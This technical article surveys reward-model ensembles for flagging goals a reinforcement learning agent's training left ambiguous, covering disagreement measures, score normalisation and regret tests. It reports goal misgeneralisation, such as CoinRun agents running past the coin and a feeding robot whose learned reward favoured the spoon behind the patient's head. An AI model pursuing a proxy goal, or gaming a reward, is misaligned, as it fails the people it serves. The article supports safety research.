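# Reward-model ensembles for detecting goals a reinforcement learning agent does not understand

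## Why training can leave a goal undetermined

A reward-model ensemble is a set of learned scoring functions, trained separately for the same task, that each rate how good an outcome is. One proposed use is to detect when an AI agent has been given a goal that its training left undetermined. The models score the possible outcomes, and if their scores diverge, this warns the agent or its operators before the agent acts. Researchers have worked on each part of this proposal, but no published experiment appears to have tested the whole.

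An agent can succeed at every task in training and still learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The proposal responds to this problem.

### Rewards, policies and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network so that the agent collects more reward. In the standard notation a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, and the training algorithm looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return

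$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Somebody has to supply $R$. For a video game a programmer can write it in a line or two. For "feed this patient gently" nobody knows how to write it, so engineers train a second network, a reward model, to estimate it from examples or from human judgements. A common method is to show a person two recordings of behaviour, A and B, and ask which is better. The network then learns scores $r$ that make the person's answers likely under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics:

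$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

A reward model of this kind serves a single task, whereas a goal-conditioned reward model also takes the goal as an input and returns $R(s,g)$, a score for how well state $s$ meets goal $g$. The same arrangement of blocks can then score high for "make a circle" and low for "make a line". *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early example, AGILE, in which a network estimated the probability that a state fulfilled an instruction. The network learned from a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished states, which served as positive examples, and from states the agent reached while trying, which served mostly as negative ones. The agent earned a reward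 of 1 whenever the estimate exceeded one half. On 990 instructions about moving coloured shapes around a grid, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time without receiving a hand-written reward.

Bahdanau and colleagues describe the reward model as learning *what* should be done and the policy as learning *how* to do it. Whether an agent has understood a goal depends mostly on whether it has learned what should be done.

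### Several goals, one training record

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A generator can produce as many different levels as training requires.

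In every training level, the coin is at the right-hand end. Let $R$ be a reward function that gives 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and let $R'$ be one that gives 1 when it first reaches the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) point out in *CoinRun* that the two functions are equal on the training levels, so adding more such levels can't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right". In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two goals by moving the coin to a random reachable spot after training. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

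The same gap appears when a system has to infer a reward function from human behaviour or comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. This is called partial identifiability, and much of it is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the point that a learner need not single out one reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome. Problems arise when reward functions agree on the training data but lead to different behaviour in some situations outside it.

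Training can leave a goal undetermined even when some of the training data distinguishes it from the alternatives. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, one that mostly calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. A maze fails to distinguish the two if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes do distinguish them, and training can stop at any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly once deployed. For example, if the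 cheese is outside the corner in one maze out of 200 and the tolerated shortfall is 1%, training can produce a mouse that ignores cheese altogether. The proof shows only that this failure is possible, and results may be better in practice. In CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in only 2% of training levels helped a great deal.

When several goals fit the training rewards, Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy if it is simpler to learn than the intended goal or offers reward more often along the way. Anything more specific is hard to predict. In one of their experiments, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, following colour over shape, in 89% of the trials they counted. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran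 a much larger study of the same kind, also in mazes and with the same training algorithm. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some of them on a second object after the first, and tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. In contrast to the earlier result, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training also still had some influence after the second.

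Brown and Young also found that their agents chose between unfamiliar objects in an orderly way, although nothing in training had told them how to choose. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairings. Someone watching one such agent would see purposeful behaviour and no sign that the same training could have produced a different goal.

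### Goal misgeneralisation and its neighbours

The CoinRun failure is an instance of goal misgeneralisation: a policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To state this formally, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the training environments, $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones, and $\pi^{R}$ a policy that maximises $R$. Armstrong and colleagues, who adapt the framework of Langosco and colleagues, count an agent with policy $\pi$ as misgeneralising if there is some other reward $R'$ for which

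$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

In training, the agent behaves as a maximiser of either reward would. Afterwards it behaves only as a maximiser of the wrong one.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation to distinguish it from mere breakdown, which requires a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compare two explanations of a policy's behaviour, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if reward in the new environment is low and the goal-directed explanation makes the behaviour more probable than the fixed-rule explanation does. In a small grid, they could calculate the probabilities exactly. A policy that walked to the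 goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and moved at random once off it. They acknowledge that the calculation is intractable in large environments. The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward must be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers one possible threshold, the value that would result if nobody deployed an agent, and classes performance below it as detrimental.

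*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the method's built-in biases and on chance factors such as the random starting values. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization, rather than a lack of ability, only if the system can still do the intended task in the new setting or would need only light retraining to do it.

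*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), the most recent formal treatment, uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two objectives have the same best policies on every training distribution. If the objectives also diverge badly elsewhere, a training procedure that is indifferent among agents that perform optimally in training may return one that pursues the wrong objective. The indifference assumption matters because real procedures favour some agents over others. In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. It may learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say, and these produce different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

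An agent that loses its competence usually does less damage than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as skilfully and accumulated penalties, doing far worse than an agent moving at random.

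Reward misgeneralisation is a fault in the reward model, which fits its training data but scores outcomes wrongly in new conditions. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in which a simulated robot spoons food into a patient's mouth. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons ranked 97.6% of new comparisons correctly. But nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, and the model had learned to use the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the lips. A policy trained on this learned reward scored 277 on it but −27 on the true reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true one.

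High accuracy on held-out data had not revealed this problem, which can occur without mislabelled data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the misgeneralisation of reward models trained on correct labels among the fundamental problems of the method. Tien and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation by whether the true reward was available during training. The CoinRun policy was trained on the true reward and still pursued the wrong goal, whereas the feeding robot never had the true reward and its policy did what the reward model rewarded.

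The distinction limits what an ensemble of reward models can reveal. The ensemble can show that the evidence was ambiguous, which is a reason to doubt any policy trained on the same evidence, but it does not examine the policy itself. Misspecification is a separate fault, in which the designers write down the wrong reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an imperfectly stated goal can also generalise badly.

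### Three ways to meet something new

A goal is out of distribution if the training data did not determine how to interpret its wording or what it means in the current situation. Novelty alone is a poor guide to whether an agent has encountered such a goal.

An instruction can be new to an agent and still have a settled meaning. Bahdanau and colleagues held back a tenth of their 990 instructions during training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. However, these instructions came from a formal grammar and recombined a small vocabulary of shapes, colours and positions. The result is no evidence about how the agent would handle a word that training had never tied to anything, which would be a harder test.

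A familiar goal can also become ambiguous when the environment changes. Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, imagines an agent trained to go through a maze to a red door, the only red object there. The agent then enters a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Its training fits at least three reward functions: one for reaching a red door, one for reaching any door, and one for reaching any red object. (Rewards for *staying* beside these objects also fit, because each training episode ended at the door, but Armstrong considers them less likely.) In the new maze, the agent can earn no reward under the first function. It would earn reward at the blue door under the second and at the red window under the third. A verbal label for the goal would not resolve the ambiguity if the label had only been paired with red doors in training.

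Sometimes the environment changes but the meaning of the instructions does not. Bahdanau and colleagues made all the red squares in their trained agent's world immovable, so some of the old ways of carrying out instructions no longer worked. Success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further on the frozen reward model's scores raised success to 69.3%. A detector for misunderstood goals should not flag this case, but one that responds to anything unusual would.

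However, cases where the goal is ambiguous are harder to separate from cases where only the surroundings are new for a learned reward than for a person. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a reward model may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states its training did not cover. A reward model can therefore be unable to score a goal reliably even when the goal's meaning is obvious to people.

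### Missing evidence and noisy judgements

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing evidence, and more data could remove it if they are the right kind. A million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right would not help distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", but a modest number with the coin elsewhere would start to.

Label noise is variation in human judgements. InstructGPT, for example, is a language model trained on human preferences. Shah and colleagues report a guess from one of its developers that when users asked harmful questions, some raters probably preferred an informative reply and others marked it down. Hiring more such raters would give a more precise measure of the disagreement but wouldn't remove it.

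When a single reward model gives a probability near one half under the Bradley–Terry formula, the judges may have been evenly divided, or the model may have had no similar training data and landed there by chance. In principle, comparing several models should distinguish these cases. The models should all give much the same middling score where judgements are plentiful but divided, whereas nothing makes their scores agree where there are no judgements. Real data are messier, and Tien and colleagues found that noise in people's stated preferences can itself push a reward model towards the wrong features.

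Shah and colleagues list, among possible remedies for goal misgeneralisation, keeping all the functions that do well on the training data, for instance as an ensemble, and deferring to humans where they disagree. Models that fit the same evidence may disagree about situations that evidence doesn't cover, and their scores can show this before the agent moves towards the door or the window. But they may also agree, since nothing so far prevents every member of an ensemble from learning to reward going right.

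## Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement

To measure disagreement, engineers collect judgements about outcomes, train several reward models on those judgements, put the models' scores on a common scale and compute the spread of the scores. Choices at each step can create disagreement unrelated to the goal or hide real disagreement about it.

Measuring disagreement between reward models began as a way to save human effort. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the game scores or the robots' reward functions. A reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and the agent trained on the model's scores. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of their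 time. To use that time well, the system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had three reward models predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, trace the idea to a 1992 method called query by committee, which selects examples for labeling where a group of models disagrees.

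Christiano and colleagues tested how much this selection helped by running an ablation, which removes one component of a system at a time. One version chose pairs at random. Another had a single reward model, so it also chose at random. Each version learned from simulated judgements, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, and Christiano and colleagues call their rule "a crude approximation". In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) interpret the same results as an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks. In the follow-up *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), some of whom had worked on the original study, found no gain over random choice and dropped the ensemble because it slowed training.

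These experiments are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar goals. Each agent had one fixed task, and disagreement was used only to pick out the more informative clips of that task. The gap in evidence between a familiar and an unfamiliar goal may be much larger than the gap between clips, and so easier to detect, but the ablation did not test this.

### Collecting the evidence

For a goal-conditioned reward model, a comparison consists of a goal $g$, an outcome $s^+$ that a person judged better and an outcome $s^-$ that the person judged worse. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ comparisons:

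$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(s_i^+,g_i)-r_\theta(s_i^-,g_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This loss turns the Bradley–Terry formula into a penalty. It is 0.13 when the better outcome scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random, so that a few mistakes would not distort the scores. Reward models for language models have the same structure, with the user's prompt in place of the goal and the reply in place of the outcome.

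The alternative is to collect success labels, which record whether an outcome meets the goal. The model outputs a probability $D(s,g)$, and the loss is $-\log D$ for a success and $-\log(1-D)$ for a failure. Bahdanau and colleagues found that as the agent improved, more of the states it reached fulfilled the instruction but still counted as failures. They therefore ranked the states by the reward model's score and discarded the highest, and got the best results by keeping only the lowest-scoring quarter. Wrong labels matter for an ensemble because members that learn from the same labels may all make the same mistake.

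*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues) describes the choice of feedback for a given domain as an open research question. Success labels have a clear advantage for measuring disagreement because they give the scores a fixed meaning.

### Random starts and resampled data

Ensemble members with the same starting parameters, data and training order would be identical. The simplest way to vary them is to give each network different random starting parameters and shuffle its data differently. A second way is bootstrapping, in which each member trains on $n$ examples drawn at random with replacement from the original $n$, so some examples appear several times in its data and others not at all.

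Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three reward models on a bootstrap sample of the data. Gleave and Irving started each reward model from a copy of the same pretrained language model, replaced the final layer with a random one, and then trained the whole network. For each reward model, they also randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each model learned from about half the data.

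Bootstrapping seems to add little. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) found that random initialization and shuffling were enough and that bootstrapping made results worse, perhaps because each network saw only about 63% of the distinct examples. In Gleave and Irving's tests, bootstrapping gave a slight improvement that could have been due to chance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that randomness in training contributed more variation than the sampling of data. Neither adds evidence that is missing from the data, so ensemble members may need deliberately diverse training to learn different goals from the original CoinRun levels.

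Another technique keeps members from becoming too similar. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta_j-\theta_j^{\text{init}}\rVert^2$ to each member's loss. This keeps member $j$ near its own random starting point unless fitting the data moves it away. The members here are small networks that share one language model, so training them takes much less compute than training several complete models.

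Ensembles are usually small. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which used disagreement to guide an agent's exploration, reported similar results with three, five and seven members. Warning about a single goal requires a more accurate measurement of disagreement, because errors can't average out as they do over a long training run. If members' scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the typical error in their estimated standard deviation would be about 46% of the true value with three members and about 28% with seven.

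### Putting the scores on a common scale

A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score under a goal leaves those differences unchanged, so it changes neither the loss nor the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Suppose one member of the ensemble scores two outcomes 2 and 0, and another scores them 12 and 10. Both predict that people will choose the first outcome 88% of the time, but their scores for it have a standard deviation of 5. Raw scores can therefore differ widely even when the models agree completely about what people prefer.

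Rescaling the scores leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the loss, because larger gaps between scores give more extreme probabilities. If judges sometimes contradict one another, the loss is lowest at a particular scale. If they never do, larger gaps always fit the judgments slightly better, so the scale depends on when training stops and how strongly it penalises large parameters.

One remedy is to standardise each member's scores:

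$$\tilde r_j(s,g)=\frac{r_j(s,g)-m_j}{d_j},$$

where $m_j$ and $d_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of member $j$'s scores on a reference set of outcomes, the same set for every member. Christiano and colleagues normalised each member in this spirit before averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues instead add a small multiple of $(r(s^+,g)+r(s^-,g))^2$ to the loss, which pulls the scores in each training pair towards a centre of zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook this step, although unconstrained constants can inflate the standard deviation.

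Neither remedy can be relied on to remove the constant that a member adds to its scores under an unfamiliar goal, because the penalty acts only on training pairs and the reference set covers only familiar goals. Two members could still favour the same outcomes and differ by a large constant. To cancel the constant, one can take each member's scores under the new goal and subtract its score for a shared baseline, such as leaving everything as it is. The resulting scores measure improvement over the baseline, but they don't show whether any outcome is good enough.

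Training on success labels avoids this problem, since a score of 0.9 is meant as a 90% chance that the outcome meets the goal. Scores from pairwise training have no such meaning, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises adding a calibration layer before using them for purposes such as safety checks. A simple layer fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to held-out outcomes with known success or failure, so that $\sigma(ar+b)$ matches the observed success rate, where $r$ is the original score. Roughly nine in ten outcomes with a calibrated score of about 0.9 should then be successes. But this check covers only labeled goals, and a model can pass it and still give meaningless probabilities for others.

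*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) compares whole reward functions using a distance called EPIC, which runs from 0 to 1. EPIC first removes reward shaping, meaning extra rewards that guide an agent without changing which policy is best. It then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate, so adding a constant or rescaling by a positive factor doesn't change the distance. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values may be inaccurate. EPIC also summarises many situations in one number, so it can't by itself identify the outcome on which two ensemble members disagree.

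### Computing the spread

Let $r_1,\dots,r_J$ be the members' scores for one outcome and goal, on a common scale, and let $\bar r$ be their mean. The usual measure of disagreement is the variance,

$$D=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2,$$

or its square root, the standard deviation, which has the same units as the scores. Some researchers divide by $J-1$ instead, which gives a noticeably larger result when there are few members. A threshold set with one version will therefore not suit the other.

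Suppose four members estimate the probability that an outcome meets a goal. For a familiar goal they give 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94. The mean is 0.955, the variance is 0.000125 and the standard deviation is about 0.011. For an unfamiliar goal they give 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, roughly thirty times as large. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so 0.35 is strong disagreement.

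The individual scores are worth checking because members can divide in different ways and still produce nearly the same variance. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.08 give almost the same standard deviation as the unfamiliar goal above. A lone outlier may come from one bad training run, whereas we would expect an even split if the evidence supported two readings of the goal.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement as the largest gap between any two members, which is 0.03 for the familiar goal and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one. The largest gap is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the two most extreme members, and adding members can never reduce it.

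### Comparing preferences and rankings

When there are at least two outcomes to compare, disagreement can be measured without comparing scores directly. Each member's scores for outcomes $a$ and $b$ give a predicted probability that a person would prefer $a$,

$$p_j=\sigma\big(r_j(a,g)-r_j(b,g)\big),$$

and the variance of $p_1,\dots,p_J$ measures disagreement. Christiano and colleagues used this quantity to choose clips, and Gleave and Irving used it for summaries of articles. Any constant that a member adds under the goal cancels out. The disadvantage is that large differences in score become invisible near certainty. A lead of five points gives a probability of 0.993 and a lead of ten gives 0.99995, so two members can differ greatly about how much better $a$ is and barely differ in $p_j$. Singhal and colleagues take the variance of the score difference $r_j(a,g)-r_j(b,g)$ when they choose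 a pair for labelling. This keeps the size of the lead, but a member with a larger scale then has more influence.

Rankings are insensitive to both constants and scale. Singhal and colleagues let each member's highest-scoring outcome count as its vote and compute the vote entropy,

$$-\sum_k v_k\ln v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the share of members voting for outcome $k$. With four members, the result is 0 if all vote for the same outcome, 0.69 if they split two against two and 1.39 if each votes for a different one. In the experiments, members voted among 20 candidate replies to each prompt. Vote entropy treats a near tie as seriously as a decisive difference, and it ignores the order of everything below first place. Eisenstein and colleagues instead calculate the rank correlation between pairs of members, which takes the whole order into account.

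Comparing ensemble members' preferences or rankings can miss disagreement about whether an outcome is good enough. Suppose the unfamiliar outcome in the example is touching a CoinRun coin halfway through the level. The four members score it 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and they score standing still 0.6, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1. All four rank touching the coin first, so the vote entropy is zero, even though two members give it a high chance of meeting the goal and two give it a low chance. An agent that has to judge whether it has understood the goal needs to detect this disagreement, though an agent that only has to pick the better of the two outcomes may not.

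### Disagreement from other causes

Label noise can spread the members' scores even when everybody understands the goal. If people compare the same two outcomes 20 times and split ten to ten, the share favouring the first outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.11 across bootstrap samples of these judgements. Members that fit their own samples closely would differ by about that much, which is ten times the spread for the familiar goal above. With 2,000 evenly split judgements, the standard deviation falls to 0.011. The extra spread in the small sample is technically epistemic, since more judgements would remove it. But it reflects uncertainty about how evenly people are split, and a detector that treated it as doubt about the goal's meaning would raise a false alarm.

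*UBP2* (2026), a planning method that learns rewards from preferences, treats plain ensemble disagreement as a mixture of epistemic and noise-related uncertainty. For its reward models it therefore uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, a measure designed to isolate the epistemic part. A related and more common calculation uses entropy, which for a probability $p$ is $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. It is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when $p$ is one half. The epistemic part is estimated as

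$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}H(p_j),$$

the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. In the table, the third row adds a familiar goal on which the judges were evenly divided.

| Case | Members' scores | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar goal | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.1835 | 0.1820 | 0.0015 |
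| Unfamiliar goal | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6931 | 0.4127 | 0.2804 |
| Familiar goal, divided judges | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0 |

The average score is 0.5 in both of the last two rows, but only the unfamiliar goal has a large difference.

This separation works only if a member's probability is near 0.5 because judges disagree. Singhal and colleagues discard pairs with an average entropy above 0.6 as inherently ambiguous, which for a single model means a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71. But members can give probabilities near 0.5 because they have learned nothing relevant, particularly if training penalises large scores. The filter would then discard pairs for which the members lack evidence, as if the labels were noisy.

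Lou and colleagues have each member of the ensemble predict both the average and the spread of human ratings, intending the spread to represent label noise. The predicted spread also grew when they tested the models on arithmetic, as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, so it evidently reflected some missing knowledge as well.

Repeated human judgements measure label noise more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) collects several ratings of the same action and keeps their spread separate from the variance of an ensemble of networks that estimate future reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets in which several people judged each comparison, so that a model can learn from the share who preferred each reply. Neither approach helps with a goal until people have judged it.

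Even without label noise, the size of the spread depends partly on how engineers set up the training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that when networks train once on a fixed dataset, their disagreement is leftover noise from their random starting values. In a case it solves exactly, the correct epistemic variance for a new input $x$ is $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx\rVert^2$, where $\tau$ describes what was plausible before training and $P_Nx$ is the part of the input about which the training data carry no information. The ensemble's variance differs from this by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the engineer's chosen scale for the random starting values. The paper concludes that disagreement does not track epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, by contrast, holds that training randomness captures the largest part of that uncertainty.

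The factor in the formula is the same for every input, so an ensemble in this setting would still disagree more on inputs further outside its training data. Its disagreement can therefore be used to compare inputs, but the absolute number means little on its own. A standard deviation of 0.35 is informative mainly because the same four members had a standard deviation of 0.011 on a familiar goal.

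## From scores on outcomes to a verdict on a goal

A spread of 0.35 describes a single outcome, but the agent needs a verdict on the whole goal, which applies to every situation the agent might bring about. Engineers therefore have to choose a set of outcomes, score each one with every ensemble member, reduce the scores to one or two numbers, and compare those numbers with a threshold.

### Choosing which outcomes to score

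In Armstrong's maze example, training paired the goal only with red doors, and the new maze has a blue door and a red window. Ensemble members that learned different interpretations of the goal would disagree at those two places and almost nowhere else. If the sampled outcomes include neither place, the ensemble gives no warning.

The sample should also leave out impossible outcomes, because ensemble members would probably disagree about them whether or not the goal is familiar. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The paper avoids such cases by drawing each next state from a model of how the environment responds to actions. This works as long as the environment still behaves as it did when the model was trained.

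Running the agent's current policy and recording where it goes is cheaper, but the sample then inherits the policy's habits. An agent that has learned to run right in CoinRun would rarely supply an outcome in which it stops for a coin elsewhere. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for informative outcomes instead. They train a model of starting states and transitions on random behaviour, then use it to construct an imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

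$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ may be the ensemble's disagreement or its predicted reward along the trajectory, and $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model. With $\lambda=0$, the search can return trajectories that people can't interpret and the agent is unlikely to encounter. A large $\lambda$ restricts the search to ordinary behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues used these trajectories to collect labels from simulated users, not to judge goals. In a navigation task, their reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the resulting agent never entered one, whereas agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. To judge a goal, one could search for high reward to find candidates for success, and for disagreement to find contested outcomes. The search for disagreement will probably find some under almost any goal, so its result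 is informative only when compared with that of an equally long search under familiar goals.

### Average, worst-case and top-ranked spread

Suppose the sample from the maze contains 100 outcomes and the ensemble has four members. Two members have learned to reward reaching a door, and two to reward reaching something red. They score the blue door 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the red window 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.4 for both. The other 98 outcomes are corridors and corners, which all four members score near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

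The average spread is then about 0.018, hardly more than the 0.011 for the familiar goal in the earlier example. Averaging hides the disagreement because it includes many outcomes that are clearly not successes.

The worst-case spread is 0.4, which is a clear warning, but it depends on a single outcome and tends to grow with the size of the sample. If one outcome in 100 produces an unusually large disagreement even under familiar goals, a sample of ten will include such an outcome about 10% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 63% of the time. Engineers who use the worst case must therefore score the same number of outcomes for every goal.

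A compromise is to take each member's highest-scoring outcome and average the spread over those outcomes only. In the maze, this selects the door and the window and gives 0.4. An agent trained on one of the members would also end up at one of these places, so disagreement there is more likely to matter. Selecting outcomes by the ensemble's mean score would be riskier. If one member in ten scores an outcome at 0.9 and the others score it at 0.05, its mean is only 0.135, and it may not be selected.

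### Disagreement that changes behaviour

Even a large spread can be harmless. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has four time steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, so uncertainty about those two foods doesn't affect the choice. The robot can choose between the routes by asking about the apple and the corn.

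In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show the same effect in a simulated driving task. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driver's preferences and compared each with the true set. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many sets of weights led to the same path. This is the harmless kind of ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe.

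Comparing the top-ranked outcomes does not fully capture this, because an agent may be unable to stay at the best one. In another of Lindner and colleagues' environments, the agent picks one of two corridors and then drifts back and forth at random. Every square in one corridor gives a reward of 0.8. Rewards in the other reach 0.91 but average only about 0.62, so the first corridor is the better choice even though the second has the best single square.

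A test based on regret compares whole policies. Let $G_j(\pi,g)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when member $j$ supplies the rewards for goal $g$, and let $\pi_i$ be the best policy according to member $i$. Then

$$\rho_{ij}(g)=G_j(\pi_j,g)-G_j(\pi_i,g)$$

is the return that the agent loses, by member $j$'s scoring, if it follows the policy that is best for member $i$. The value is zero when $i$'s policy is also best for $j$. It need not equal $\rho_{ji}$, so a cautious test takes the largest value over all ordered pairs.

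Wilde and colleagues defined regret as a ratio of costs. Lindner and colleagues switched to a difference of returns, because the ratio makes sense only when all rewards are positive. Both groups used regret to choose which behaviours a person should compare, and it did worse in Lindner and colleagues' experiments than in Wilde and colleagues'. Neither group tested using regret to flag a goal.

The following cases apply the test to two members in the maze, where the agent can reach either the door or the window.

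| Case | Member 1: door, window | Member 2: door, window | Largest standard deviation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Different scores, same choice | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Near tie | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.89 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

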